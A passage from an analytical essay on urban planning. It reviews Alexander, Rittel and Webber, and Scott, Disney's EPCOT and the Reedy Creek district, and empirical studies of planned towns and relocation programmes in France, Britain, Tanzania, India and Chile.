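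Alexander's example is a street corner in Berkeley, where a newsrack stood in the entrance of a drugstore. People waiting for the traffic light read the headlines and sometimes bought a paper. The light, the pavement and the rack worked together as one unit. The drugstore, its entrance and the rack formed another, so the two units overlapped at the rack. A planner who put traffic in one zone and shops in another would eliminate the newspaper sales without knowing they had existed.

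He used a count to show how much a tree leaves out. A tree of 20 elements can have at most 19 groups, not counting groups of one. Each new group must join at least two pieces that were separate before, and at most 19 such joins are possible before everything is in one group. If groups can overlap freely, any combination of elements can be a group. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, or 1,048,555 without the empty one and the 20 single elements.

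Alexander makes a mistake in applying his own definition. A small collection that he presents as a semilattice contains the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} but not their intersection, {2, 3}. Adding that set corrects the example, and the mistake doesn't affect the count.

He then makes two claims about real cities. The first is that their social life overlaps. The sociologist Ruth Glass had recommended dividing Middlesbrough, in northern England, into 29 neighbourhoods, but the catchment areas she found for schools, clubs, shops and post offices matched neither those neighbourhoods nor one another. The second is that planned cities are trees, including Chandigarh, with its ranked commercial centres, and Brasília, where main roads feed smaller roads that feed the superblocks. If both claims are true, planned cities have no physical place for much of what people do.

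He argues that designers draw trees because one person can't hold anything more complicated in mind. Asked to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball, people may group them as fruits and balls, or as small round things and large oval ones. They can switch between the two groupings but can't picture both at once.

Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, agree that a city isn't a tree but reject most of the rest of Alexander's argument. They object that he compares the street layouts of planned cities such as Chandigarh with the social life of old ones such as Cambridge, where he counts places like coffee bars. A fair test would also trace the errands and friendships of people in Chandigarh, and it would almost certainly find plenty of overlap. Residents of the new cities also added overlaps that the plan had left out, as when shopkeepers in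 Brasília turned a delivery road into a shopping street.

Harary and Rockey also show that Alexander's alternative, the semilattice, does not separate grown cities from designed ones. Their definition requires any two points in a semilattice to have a single nearest point from which one can reach both. Junctions in an ordinary street grid like Manhattan's may not have one, but the walking routes of Christianopolis, a walled utopia that Johann Valentin Andreae alone designed and drew in 1619, meet the definition.

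A semilattice allows a million groups, but this does not show how many a city needs. Alexander admitted that he could not yet draw a plan for a semilattice city, and that overlap has to be of the right kind, since "a garbage can is full of overlap." His article gives good reason to distrust a plan that assigns everything exactly one place, but it offers little help in drawing a better one.

### Problems with no final statement

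Rittel and Webber, Berkeley professors of design and city planning respectively, begin *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) by praising their profession. Experts had paved the streets, piped in clean water, built sewers and largely ended the worst epidemics. These problems were relatively easy, they argue, because people agreed on what was wrong. They call the remaining problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as a chess puzzle, where the player knows the rules and can tell when the puzzle is solved.

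"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that social problems have no optimal solution. How people explain a problem partly determines how they try to solve it. Someone who attributes poverty to a lack of skills will propose schools, while someone who attributes it to illness will propose clinics, and no rule settles which explanation is right. People with different values will also judge the results differently, so no test can show that a solution is correct. Nor can planners safely experiment, because a city that builds a freeway to see how it works can't easily undo the result. Rittel and Webber conclude that planning should be a continuing argument among the people affected.

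Before optimizing from the top down, someone must decide what to measure and which options to allow, and Rittel and Webber say this is the wicked part. Under the Chinese sunlight rule, for example, once officials had chosen an hour of winter sun as their standard, they could calculate the distance between blocks with simple trigonometry. The hard part was deciding to favor sunlight over shorter journeys to work, which they could not do with a formula.

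Results often don't settle the argument over a policy. Suppose a city hires more police, and both arrests and crimes go up. Supporters can say that crime would have risen even more without the extra police, or that the policy needs more time. Defenders and critics of a master plan can reason the same way, because nobody can observe the city that would have grown up without it.

Rittel and Webber also disagree with reformers who, like Popper, rely on small steps. A small improvement can make a larger one harder. Computerising a bad office procedure, for example, makes it cheaper to run but more expensive to replace.

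The line between tame and wicked problems is less clear than "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" suggests. The paper counts sewers among the easy problems, yet engineers in Paris doubted that the sewers could carry solid waste, and landlords fought for years over who should pay for connections. The problem looks tame now partly because the city solved it. Later measurements also settled some of the dispute by giving a fair idea of how many years of life the connections added, though they can't show how the bill should be divided.

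The freeway example supports open debate and, where possible, reversible steps. The Brazilian court supported open debate when it made officials answer residents' comments on Brasília's preservation plan. Planners can sometimes make a trial cheaper, for instance by running a bus along a route before they lay tracks. The example doesn't justify leaving things alone, because doing nothing also has lasting effects, such as those on people who grow up in a district without drains.

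### Scott's four conditions

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) combines much of this criticism with a theory of why states simplify society. To tax and conscript people, officials have to know who they are and what they own, so they try to make society legible, meaning simple enough to record and steer. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered people to take permanent surnames from an official list, and forbade officials to accept documents that used any others. France taxed houses by their doors and windows, a convenient proxy for size. Peasants responded by building homes with fewer openings, and Scott says their health suffered for more than a century.

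Scott argues that a plan is always simpler than the society it describes, and that a working community depends on informal habits and local knowledge that the plan leaves out and can't create. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with even rows of spruce and pine. DeLong reports that profits rose for about the first century. But the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that fed the soil, and trees of one age and species were vulnerable to storms and pests. Scott concludes that people who follow a plan and nothing else will fail, and that a state strong enough to suppress everything outside the plan will do great damage.

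He does not conclude that all planning ends in disaster. As Slate Star Codex sets out the claim, the worst disasters need four things together:

- a government that wants to make its people and territory legible
- a high-modernist belief that experts can redesign society
- an authoritarian state that can force the design on people
- a civil society too weak to resist.

This claim is about all four together and doesn't cover cases where one is missing. An accurate population register can be ordinary administration under an elected government. The Netherlands had one that recorded where Jews lived, and after the German invasion the occupiers used it to help find them.

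The main disasters Scott describes met all four conditions. The Soviet state forced peasants onto collective farms, and by high estimates around 10 million people died. Tanzania's government moved some five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976, often far from their fields or on poor soil. Peasants there could still run away, smuggle and work slowly, and the government was too weak to stop them. Scott thought this limited the scheme's damage, as his theory would predict.

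None of the planned cities did harm on that scale, and in each of them somebody was able to resist. In Paris, Haussmann served an emperor, but property owners had courts and votes on their side. Their tenants had neither the money nor the legal rights to resist, and many lost their homes. Chandigarh's builders went on strike and won plots, but only temporary ones. Around Brasília, officials suppressed the squatters' associations and later moved tens of thousands of people to Ceilândia. Scott's fourth condition therefore seems to apply to groups as well as to whole countries, since a city with a lively civil society can still mistreat people who have no part in it.

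DeLong complains that Scott rediscovered Hayek's argument without saying so. The book mentions Hayek several times, but not his 1945 essay, which makes the same case about what people on the spot know. DeLong suspects that Scott was afraid of seeming to defend free markets, since his introduction insists that markets can impose uniformity as badly as states do. DeLong says Scott doesn't demonstrate this, noting that shoppers freely buy bland, machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap.

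This dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects how much weight the criticism should carry. If Scott's argument about local knowledge is Hayek's, the two works don't support it independently, although Scott's cases are new evidence for it. Hayek's essay explains why a central authority makes mistakes, but it lacks Scott's political theory of why some governments can continue with a mistake after its victims have pointed it out.

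Scott's choice of cases is a more serious problem. Because his book is about failures, it can show that disasters had these four features in common, but not how often governments with all four cause disasters. If a hundred governments had all four features and ten of them caused a catastrophe, a historian who studied only those ten would find the features every time. Slate Star Codex points out that Scott himself concedes that old, unplanned cities had no sewers and terrible cholera, that scientific farming has fed enormous numbers of people, and that standard measures stopped local lords from cheating with bigger baskets. It also offers Japan after 1868 as a counterexample, because the Meiji government changed most of the country's institutions at once and succeeded.

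The same review uses Brasília less carefully. After twenty years the planned city was only half full while nearly a million people lived in the settlements around it, and the review infers that people didn't want to live in what the modernists had built. But state allocation and high prices had kept many people out of the core, and the government had moved others to the satellite cities. Holston's interviews are better evidence than the empty space, and they show that some residents did dislike the core.

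### The harm done by unplanned growth

The critics often compare planned cities with very attractive old ones. Christopher Alexander's examples of natural cities include Siena and Kyoto, and Jacobs lived in Greenwich Village. A family arriving in a poor, fast-growing city cannot choose to live in places like these. For that family, it is fairer to compare a planned settlement like Ceilândia with the poorest edge of São Paulo, where far fewer homes had sewers.

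Unplanned growth also limits what a city can do later. Once houses cover the ground where a main road or a drain should go, the city has to demolish them or go without. In Vicente Pires, outside Brasília, the houses came first and the drains later. Haussmann demolished parts of central Paris partly because earlier governments had let it fill up without reserving land for the streets and sewers it would need.

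## EPCOT, 1966 to 1982, and what replaced it

Haussmann had to demolish parts of old Paris to build his streets. The film producer Walt Disney hoped to avoid demolition by "starting from scratch on virgin land". By the autumn of 1965, Disney's agents had secretly bought about 27,100 acres (11,000 hectares) of swamp and scrub near Orlando, Florida, at an average of $185 an acre. In October 1966, less than two months before his death, he recorded a film about the city he wanted to build there, the Experimental Prototype Community of Tomorrow, or EPCOT. Disney promised that EPCOT would "never be completed", whereas Le Corbusier had wanted plans that would hold for fifty years.

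### A city under constant revision

Disney's designers planned EPCOT for about 20,000 residents and laid it out like a wheel. A 50-acre, air-conditioned centre of shops, theatres and offices would stand under a single roof, with a hotel of thirty or more storeys rising from the middle. Apartment buildings would surround the centre, followed by a green belt with schools, churches and playgrounds, and then detached houses along the spokes.

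The centre would have three levels, with lorries passing through on the lowest, cars on the middle one and pedestrians on top. Residents would ride to the centre in small electric cars that never stopped moving. Motors in the track would drive these cars, so one faulty car could not hold up the line. Many residents would then change to a monorail to reach jobs in the theme park or a 1,000-acre industrial park. The film's narrator expected most residents to use their own cars only for weekend trips.

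Much of this was in keeping with the Athens Charter, but Disney expected his plan to be less permanent. He warned viewers that the drawings might change "time and time again". American companies would use the city to test new products, and builders would make the houses easy to alter so that the tests could continue. Continual change was more believable for kitchens than for the layout, because two levels of road under a roofed city centre are very hard to move.

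### Tenants without votes

Disney's terms for residents were strict. *A commodified utopia* (Arnold, 2002) quotes him as saying, "There will be no landowners and therefore no voting control." People would rent their houses, everyone would have to work, and nobody could retire there. There would be no slums "because we won't let them develop". Arnold took these remarks from a later book about Disney World. The film was milder. It promised "employment for all" and did not mention voting.

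The terms suited a city that its managers meant to keep changing. A tenant has much less say than an owner, who can refuse an experimental heating system. Voters can stop a trial they dislike, or elect someone who will. The fan site Theme Park Tourist (2015) explains that Disney gave residents no vote so that he could make decisions quickly. It suggests elsewhere that he required residents to work so that each would have a stake in the city's future.

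Disney also wanted control because of what had happened around Disneyland, his first theme park, in California. It had less than 200 acres, and other people's motels and neon signs soon surrounded it. He complained in 1965 that nearby hotels tripled their prices and his company got the blame. He learned from this "to control the environment", as *ON E.P.C.O.T, INNOVATION & THE FUTURE* quotes him.

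Someone who worked on the film recalled in AllEars' *Walt Disney World Chronicles* that Disney kept returning to the "needs of the people", and also remembered the argument that the company had to keep control in order to stay flexible. But Maletic (2003) points out that the houses were to be adaptable so that companies could show off their products, not so that residents could arrange them as they liked. Families in EPCOT would have had to live with alterations the company chose, whereas Chandigarh's families at least chose their own.

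Disney had reason to trust this method because it had worked at Disneyland, where his staff tried things, watched the crowds and replaced whatever failed. Visitors who disliked the park could stay away, but EPCOT tenants who disliked the city would have had to give up their homes and very probably their jobs to leave, so many would have stayed. The company would have needed another way to find out what they thought, and the film doesn't describe one.

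Brasília had both a fixed plan and planners whom its residents couldn't vote out, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the city's problems. EPCOT would have had unaccountable planners but no fixed plan. Its managers expected to try things and correct their mistakes, which would have avoided part of Popper's objection, but they would also have decided what counted as a mistake.

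Nobody ever lived in EPCOT, so the plan can't show whether tenants would have loved the short journeys to work or hated having engineers come into their kitchens every spring. It is evidence only of what planners ask for. Disney wanted continual improvement and asked for ownership of all the housing and freedom from local votes. This is a single case, and people about to negotiate with a government often ask for more than they need.

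### One vote per acre

Disney's "therefore" makes more sense under Florida's drainage law, which gave landowners votes by acreage, than in ordinary cities, where tenants vote. In May 1966 a court created a drainage district at the company's request, and the company could then outvote the few landowners there who had refused to sell.

The company wanted much wider powers, and in February 1967 its executives showed the film to Florida's leading politicians in an Orlando theatre. In it, Disney asked for "flexibility" and for the freedom "to make decisions based on standards of performance". The company offered to invest $600 million. Harlan Hanson, who ran the local planning agency, later said that everyone was spellbound and that "it was as though they'd put a gun to our head." The legislature passed the bills in under a month, and the governor signed them on 12 May.

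The main act turned the drainage district into the Reedy Creek Improvement District. The new district could zone land, write its own building codes, run roads and utilities, levy taxes, borrow money and take land by eminent domain. County building and zoning rules no longer applied. The district could also build an airport and a nuclear power station, though it never did. The act's preamble, reprinted in Reedy Creek Improvement District (2015), gives the purpose as "a broad and flexible program of experimentation and development".

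Landowners elected the five supervisors who governed the district, with one vote per acre. A plot of half an acre or less carried no vote, and in a block of privately owned flats the vote belonged to the owners' association. If 4,000 families had bought houses on quarter-acre plots, they would together have owned 1,000 acres and had no votes, while a company with 20,000 acres would have had 20,000 votes.

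Supervisors had to own land in the district. OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, found in *Central Florida's Reedy Creek Improvement District Has Wide-Ranging Authority* (2004) that a Disney affiliate had always given each supervisor about five acres and kept an option to buy the land back at any time. At the time of the report, Disney World owned 17,119 of the district's 24,969 acres.

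Some ordinary voting remained, since residents had to approve any bonds backed by the district's general credit. Arnold adds that Florida law required an elected government for planning and zoning, so the district contained two tiny cities, and the company picked their few residents. The 2000 census counted 39 people in them. The company would have found an electorate drawn from 20,000 tenants much harder to manage.

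In 1968 the state challenged the district's first bonds in court, partly on the ground that they mainly served one company. The Florida Supreme Court upheld them. Ervin (1968), in *State v. Reedy Creek Improvement District*, wrote for the court that any benefit to private business was incidental and that "numerous inhabitants of the District" would also benefit, but the district never gained numerous inhabitants. Three of the seven justices agreed about the bonds but thought the case did not require a full ruling on the district's powers.

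Later assessments of the district disagree, and the two main ones offer little evidence of how well it served people. OPPAGA thought the existing checks were generally sufficient, but did not review the district's performance. Kochan (2023), in *Governance Analysis of Reedy Creek Improvement Act*, objected that a district with fewer than 100 residents had no voting public to restrain abuse or favouritism. The objection is fair, but the report came from the district's new management, after the state had taken control of the board from Disney.

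Disney sometimes used its influence against public services. According to Arnold, one of its decisions in 1989 helped to defeat a proposed high-speed train between Orlando's airport and the Epcot theme park. The train would have been useful to many travellers, but it would also have made it easier for Disney's guests to spend money elsewhere.

### From city to theme park

The company opened Walt Disney World in October 1971 with a theme park and hotels. By then it had abandoned the city, and Arnold says it has never made its reasons clear.

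Disney had left his successors without answers to some basic questions, such as how the schools would work and whether visiting executives would have the same rights as permanent residents, as Theme Park Tourist recounts. By another account, managers feared lawsuits from residents who had no vote. That seems plausible, since managers would have had to give 20,000 people a say or defend the refusal in court. Money probably mattered too. Disney had said in the film that no single company could build EPCOT, whereas his staff already knew how to build a theme park and sell tickets to it.

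In 1978 the company began to promote EPCOT Center, a permanent world's fair with no working city. The change confused so many people that the staff magazine printed answers to questions about it in 1982, as Crawford describes in *Chattin' With Nunis, May 1982*. Arnold reports that the company had also brought out Disney's old film to win support for the new park, which looked nothing like the city he had described. EPCOT Center opened in 1982, and visits to Disney World rose from 13 or 14 million a year to nearly 23 million.

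Disney kept the governmental powers it had obtained while promising to build a city. The political scientist Richard Foglesong, whose book *Married to the Mouse* is reviewed in the Orlando Weekly, argues that the city "was the reason for their governmental powers". Disney did carry out some of the promised experiments. It used its own building codes to try new materials and methods, and it removed rubbish through pneumatic tubes beneath the park. But the people who tried out these ideas were guests and employees who did not live there.

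### Celebration

Celebration, a town Disney began in the mid-1990s, is the closest thing to EPCOT that the company built. Like EPCOT, it was planned for about 20,000 people. This time Disney sold the houses, and it removed the town's 4,900 acres from the Reedy Creek district. Arnold says it removed the land because property owners' votes would have weakened its control of the district.

Under the acreage rule, that danger looks small, because Celebration covered less than a fifth of the land and most family plots would presumably have been too small to carry a vote. Residents' ordinary votes, on bonds and in city elections, were probably the greater threat. Although the decision came some twenty-five years later and under different managers, it makes it more believable that fear of voters had counted against the original city.

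Residents still objected to the company's control. The blogger ivyfic writes in *Married to the Mouse*, a set of notes on Foglesong's book, that the homeowners' association's bylaws left Disney permanently in charge. Residents were angry about decisions the company made alone, particularly about the school, and set up their own council to oppose the company. Maletic adds that the town's rules extended to porch furniture.

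These sources are thin and don't show how many residents minded. Many buyers may have liked strict rules that also bound their neighbours. Celebration is also a poor test of EPCOT because its residents owned their homes and could sell them. Still, people who had chosen to live in a Disney town wanted a say in how their children were taught, and parents renting in EPCOT would have had fewer ways to object.

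### The state takes the board

In 2022 Disney publicly opposed a Florida law, championed by Governor Ron DeSantis, that restricted teaching about gender and sexuality in schools. That April the legislature passed a bill to dissolve the Reedy Creek district (Lodewick, 2022, *Florida is about to crush a half century of special privileges*).

Dissolving the district would have been awkward because it ran the utilities and owed money to bondholders. In February 2023 the legislature kept it, along with its debts and contracts, and renamed it the Central Florida Tourism Oversight District. More importantly, the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2023-5, Laws of Florida* (2023) gave the governor the power to appoint the board, which landowners had previously elected. Governor DeSantis named five supervisors on 27 February, the day the act took effect. Several lawsuits and a settlement followed, according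 to Disney Food Blog's *Gov DeSantis Appoints 3 New Board Members to Central Florida Tourism Oversight* (2025).

By January 2026, DeSantis had replaced all five of his original appointees. The board still has five members, and the state senate must approve their appointments. It meets about once a month. According to the Central Florida Tourism Oversight District's *Board of Supervisors* page, the public may speak at its meetings.

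Disney controlled the board for nearly 56 years and lost it in a dispute over school policy, not over the condition of the roads or drains. The new supervisors answer to a governor elected statewide, so they are more accountable to Floridians in general than Disney's nominees were, but the district's few residents still can't elect them.

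## What larger samples of planned towns and relocated residents show

Celebration is one of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of planned communities that governments and companies have built since the Second World War. Few are well known, and until recently most scholars studied them one at a time. Researchers have begun to count planned towns and to compare both their residents and people relocated by housing programmes with similar people elsewhere.

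*Introducing the New Cities Map* (Thompson, Lockhart and Siame, 2023) lists 353 new cities that governments or developers announced between 1945 and 2021. Each city met at least three of five conditions: its promoters called it a city, it had or planned for 100,000 residents, it had or planned a school, one body coordinated the building, and it had its own government. China has 61 of them, and nearly half of the announcements came in the last 20 years of the period.

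In Asia the average project has 240 per cent more residents than its planners intended, and in South America 320 per cent more. In sub-Saharan Africa, and in the Middle East and North Africa, the average project has fewer than planned. Thompson and colleagues think these regional differences are mostly due to age, since the average project in sub-Saharan Africa was 13 years old in 2022 and the average European one was 47. They conclude that many new cities will fill up in time, and that critics who call them white elephants are wrong.

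The averages can't support such a broad conclusion. Suppose planners intend five towns to hold 100,000 people each. Four stay half empty, while the fifth grows to 1.5 million. The fifth is 1,400 per cent above plan and the others are 50 per cent below, so the towns average 240 per cent above plan even though most are half empty.

The conditions for entering the list also push the average up. A town planned for 30,000 people meets the population condition if it grew to 150,000, but not if it stayed at 20,000. Because 98 per cent of the listed cities meet that condition, a town with a modest plan usually appears only if it outgrew the plan. The data are also rough. Some population figures were ten years old when the team collected them, and one Canadian project supposedly planned to put 100,000 people on 0.28 square kilometres.

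The Charter Cities Institute, which ran the project, promotes charter cities, new cities with special powers to make their own rules. A later edition, *Introducing the New Cities Map* (2024), states the institute's aim as lifting "tens of millions of people out of poverty" through better-governed new cities. The institute therefore has an interest in favorable findings about new cities, although it has put its data and sources online for others to check.

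Even a perfect count would show only how many people came, not where they and their jobs would have gone without the new towns.

### Five new towns around Paris

In the 1970s the French government developed five new towns around Paris, including Marne-la-Vallée. Loumeau (2024), in *Accommodating the Rise in Urbanisation*, estimates that by 2015 the metropolitan area's population was 18 per cent higher, its output 11 per cent higher and its average commuting time 6.9 per cent lower than they would have been without the new towns.

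The imaginary Paris comes from a spatial equilibrium model. Models of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. The researcher divides the region into small areas and records how many people live and work in each, what space costs there, and how long it takes to travel between them.
2. The researcher assumes that people weigh wages, housing costs, travel time and local attractions when they choose where to live and work, and that firms weigh land prices against how productive they would be in each place.
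3. Working backwards from the observed pattern, the researcher calculates how productive and how pleasant each area must be for people and firms to have chosen as they did.
4. The researcher then takes away whatever the new towns added and recalculates everyone's choices. Rents fall in the places people leave and rise in the places they go to, which makes some of them move again. The calculation stops when nobody would gain by moving.

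A made-up example shows why the rents matter. Suppose 1,000 people choose between a new town, an older suburb of the same metropolis and the rest of the country, in proportion to scores of 3, 2 and 5. The metropolis then has 500 residents, 300 of them in the new town. Without its railway and offices, the new town's score would drop to 1. If rents stayed the same, the metropolis would have 375 residents, and the new town would seem to have raised the metropolis's population by a third. But rents in the unimproved town would fall, and rents elsewhere would rise as people arrived. If these changes moved the scores to 1.4, 1.8 and 4.8, the metropolis would have 400 residents, so the true increase would be 25 per cent.

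Simpler comparisons miss these knock-on effects. An earlier paper, *Metropolitan Structures* (Loumeau, 2020), compared the nine suburban centres that France built with the two it planned but never built. Population growth shifted towards the nine. But a new town can grow by drawing people away from its neighbours, so this comparison can't show whether the region gained anything. Cosentino (2026) describes the same difficulty in studying metro lines, because workers move, land prices adjust and the effects spread through the whole city.

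Loumeau's three results are less impressive when taken together. If a city's population rises by 18 per cent and its output by 11 per cent, its output per person falls by about 6 per cent, because 1.11 ÷ 1.18 = 0.94. The newcomers may still earn more than they would have elsewhere, so people can gain even if the average falls. The earlier paper put the gain in national welfare at 0.7 per cent, which is worthwhile but small.

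The towns are also smaller than planners expected. In 2010 they held 7.9 per cent of the population of the Paris agglomeration and a slightly smaller share of its economy. An 18 per cent increase in the metropolis's population means about 15 per cent of its people would otherwise have lived elsewhere (18 ÷ 118). So unless the boundaries of the agglomeration and the metropolis differ a great deal, about half of the extra people must live outside the new towns. That could happen if the towns relieved pressure on rents and roads elsewhere in the region, but much of the estimated benefit then depends on the model.

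Loumeau's two papers also differ in the scale of the effect they report. In the earlier one, nine centres across France added about 900,000 urban residents by 2015. In the later one, five centres near Paris added about 1.8 million people, or 15 per cent of a metropolis of some 12 million. The figures don't strictly conflict, because someone who moves from Lyon to Paris adds to the population of Paris but not to France's urban population. Still, models of this kind are sensitive to their assumptions. *Spatial scale of agglomeration and dispersion* (2019) shows, with an example from Japan, that seemingly harmless choices can lead to markedly different predictions about which regions gain.

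Loumeau checked the Paris results against all 314 new towns he counts as developed worldwide between 1992 and 2012. He used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that got a new town with the change over the same years in places that didn't. If the first group grew by 30 per cent and the second by 20, the estimated effect of the new towns would be 10 percentage points. Loumeau considers the Paris findings confirmed. The larger sample makes it less likely that Paris is an exception, but governments often build where they already expect growth, and the estimate would include some of that growth.

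The evidence is reasonably good for new towns tied to a large, successful city, the type Bertaud also exempts from his general scepticism. We can infer little from it about a capital built in empty country.

### A town that ages all at once

British governments built new towns under an act of 1946, and around 2.8 million people live in them today, according to the Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the professional body for British planners. Public corporations took government loans of up to sixty years, bought mostly farmland, and expected to repay them from rents and land sales. Buying the land before building a town let the public keep much of the rise in its value, whereas in Haussmann's Paris more and more of that gain had gone to property owners.

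In 2002 a House of Commons committee found that many of the new towns had done well economically, but that their roads, drains and houses were wearing out at the same time because they had been built at the same time. Local councils had inherited much of the ageing property, while a national agency held the more valuable land. In an older town, owners replace buildings at different times, which spreads the cost over many years. A plan for a new town can look financially sound for decades if it leaves out the repairs that come due later.

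Planners have since paid more attention to how a new town can change. RTPI's *Futureproof New Towns interim report* (2025) looks for lessons in flexibility and adaptability from new towns around the world. The full report, *Futureproof New Towns*, includes case studies of Chandigarh, the Brazilian city of Curitiba, and Daybreak, a private development in Utah. Chandigarh is a useful case because property owners and officials there have spent more than twenty years arguing over whether a house may contain three apartments.

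### Plots before houses in Tanzania

In the 1970s and 1980s, the World Bank and the Tanzanian government tried a much lighter kind of plan. On empty land at the edges of seven cities, they marked out house plots, laid mostly unpaved roads and brought in water mains. Families paid a fee for a plot and built their own homes. The programme, called Sites and Services, created 12 neighbourhoods this way. In 12 others, it brought roads and water to existing slums.

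Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2021), in *Planning ahead for better neighborhoods*, measured what had become of these places by the 2010s. They compared buildings just inside the boundary of each planned area with buildings just outside it, on land that had also been empty when the programme began. Soil, distance to jobs and the city's fortunes are nearly the same on both sides of the boundary, so if housing quality changes sharply there, the plan is the most likely cause.

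Housing quality jumped at the line. Houses inside it were larger, more regularly laid out and more often connected to electricity. They also stood closer together, so lower density doesn't explain the better housing. Roads and water mains inside the line were still better decades after the programme ended.

Michaels and colleagues estimate that in Dar es Salaam the plan raised the value of land by at least $75 to $100 per square metre of plot, in 2017 prices, and that the whole programme cost at most $13 per square metre. They inferred the land values from housing quality using a model, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gain would still cover the cost unless they had overestimated it by a factor of nearly six.

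Michaels and colleagues argue that public and private spending supported each other. A family is more willing to build a solid house if it has a secure plot on a road, and owners of solid houses have a reason to look after the road. In the upgraded slums, people already had cheap houses that weren't worth tearing down, and many couldn't afford to replace them. By the 2010s, those slums had no better roads or water than nearby areas, and their housing was about the same or worse. The researchers are more cautious about this result because the slums were already inhabited when the programme reached them, and so may have differed from nearby areas from the start.

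Some of the improvement came from who moved in. By 2012 residents of the planned areas were better educated than people nearby, and probably richer. When Michaels and colleagues compared houses with the same owner on either side of the boundary, the difference in quality shrank by no more than a third. The poor had not all left, since about 45 per cent of adults in the planned areas had no more than primary schooling. Poor families who sold their plots probably made money on them.

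Land value is a flawed measure of success here, as it was in Chandigarh. A planner seeking the highest total value would lay out larger plots, but smaller plots would help more people because more poor families could afford one.

The Tanzanian programme comes close to Bertaud's street plan, because the authorities decided where the roads, pipes and plot boundaries went and let the owners build the houses. In Vicente Pires, outside Brasília, people had built their houses before the authorities put in roads and pipes.

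### The housing lottery in Ahmedabad

To learn how people fare when officials choose their new homes, researchers would ideally move some families at random and leave the rest where they were. A trade union in the Indian city of Ahmedabad came close to this in 1987.

The union, the Self Employed Women's Association, represented poor women who rolled cheap cigarettes at home. It had campaigned for subsidised housing for them, and 497 women entered a lottery for the homes. At a public meeting, a union leader drew 110 names from a bowl. The homes took six years to build because the authorities struggled to find land, and the land they found was 12 kilometres from the city centre.

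The houses were small (about 19 square metres) but sturdy and cheap. A winner paid 124 rupees a month, less than half the losers' average rent. The contract also promised her ownership after 20 years if all 110 winners stayed and made every payment, but not all of them did, so nobody got a title.

In 2007, Barnhardt, Field and Pande (2016), in *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?*, found and surveyed 89 per cent of the women who had entered, or their families. They estimated

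Y(i) = α + β·W(i) + γ·X(i) + ε(i)

where Y is an outcome such as income for woman i, W is 1 if she won and 0 if she lost, and X covers characteristics such as caste and religion. Because chance decided who won, the losers show fairly well what would have happened to the winners without the offer. The number of interest is β, the average difference between the two groups.

By the time of the survey, 34 per cent of the winners had never moved in, and 32 per cent had moved in but later left. They gave up a very large subsidy, although some recovered part of it by illegally selling or letting the house.

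| | Losers | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from home to city centre | 4.6 km | 6.4 km |
| Has a private toilet | 80% | 92% |
| Monthly household income | 4,205 rupees | 3,912 rupees |
| Children's schooling | 7.5 years | 7.0 years |
| Has someone to borrow from or lend to | 93% | 84% |
| Neighbours had recently solved a problem together | 19% | 38% |

The differences in income and schooling were small enough to be due to chance, and health was about the same in both groups. Barnhardt and colleagues conclude that the programme had negligible long-run economic value. This fairly summarises the averages, but the income estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a loss of about a fifth to a gain of about 8 per cent.

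The losses in the women's social lives are clearer. Winners' adult children lived about twice as far from their mothers as losers' children did. After an earthquake, riots and an epidemic, losers received an average of 71 rupees in help from people they knew, while winners received nothing. The sum is tiny, but having a neighbour who will lend money or rice for a day matters a lot to people without savings or insurance.

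These figures understate the effect on the women who moved, because they include winners who never moved. Winning raised the share of families who ever lived in the colony by 60 percentage points. If winning had no effect on those who didn't move, the 9-point fall in having someone to borrow from corresponds to a fall of about 15 points among those who did (9 ÷ 0.60).

About three-quarters of the women who left the colony and gave a reason named some form of isolation. One husband had kept his job in a city shop and cycled an hour to reach it, sometimes until he fell ill from exhaustion. Another family left after their son had a dangerous fever and they could not find a proper doctor nearby.

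The one good effect of isolation was that neighbours in the colony cooperated twice as often, but they became less involved in the union that had won them the houses.

This is probably a favourable case for such a scheme. The women had asked for housing, and since they worked at home, they had less to lose from a remote address than most people. They entered the lottery before anyone knew where the houses would be, so they had volunteered for a subsidised home but not for that location. They could also go back, and Barnhardt and colleagues think the families the move would have hurt most left fairly quickly. The finding that winners were no worse off on average therefore depends partly on their freedom to reject the houses.

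### Santiago's cleared slums

Between 1979 and 1985, Chile's military government cleared slums across Santiago and gave the residents basic houses. Some families got a house where their slum had stood, but the government sent most families to poor districts, often at the edge of the city. In *Sent Away*, Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera traced the children of both groups into adulthood.

Both groups got a house, so any difference between them comes from the place and the move rather than the building. The children the government moved away earned about 10 per cent less as adults than those who stayed, and had about half a year less schooling. Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera attribute the loss to worse conditions in the new districts and the break-up of families' social networks.

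The Santiago result is less certain than Ahmedabad's because the government didn't use a lottery to decide who moved. Officials may have kept residents in place where a slum was easier to rebuild, and the researchers had to adjust for such differences. But American evidence points the same way. Barnhardt and colleagues note that children who moved out of poor neighbourhoods before they were 13, through a voluntary programme that also used a lottery, did better as adults. Moving to a better neighbourhood seems to help children, and moving to a worse one, as happened in Santiago, seems to harm them.

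The Chilean programme used houses as a proxy for welfare. Every family had a house, so an official who counted houses would have thought the programme a success. But the government could build the most houses for its money on cheap land, and that land was cheap because it was far from the things families needed.

Taken together, these studies support putting down roads, pipes and plots before people settle and letting them choose whether to come. They count against letting planners also decide which families will live where. Both patterns have exceptions. Slum upgrading in Tanzania left everyone in place but brought little lasting gain, while the squatters whom Brazil's government moved to Ceilândia ended up with far better sewers than people on the poorest edge of São Paulo.

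## The Line and other new-city projects since 2000

In Tanzania's Sites and Services programme, the authorities laid out plots and families built the houses, whereas The Line would have left its residents nothing to build. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia announced it in January 2021 as the centrepiece of NEOM, a region of 26,500 square kilometres in the north-west of the country. He had launched NEOM in 2017 to make the economy less dependent on oil. A company of the same name, controlled by the sovereign wealth fund, PIF, and chaired by the crown prince, is developing the region.

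### What NEOM promised

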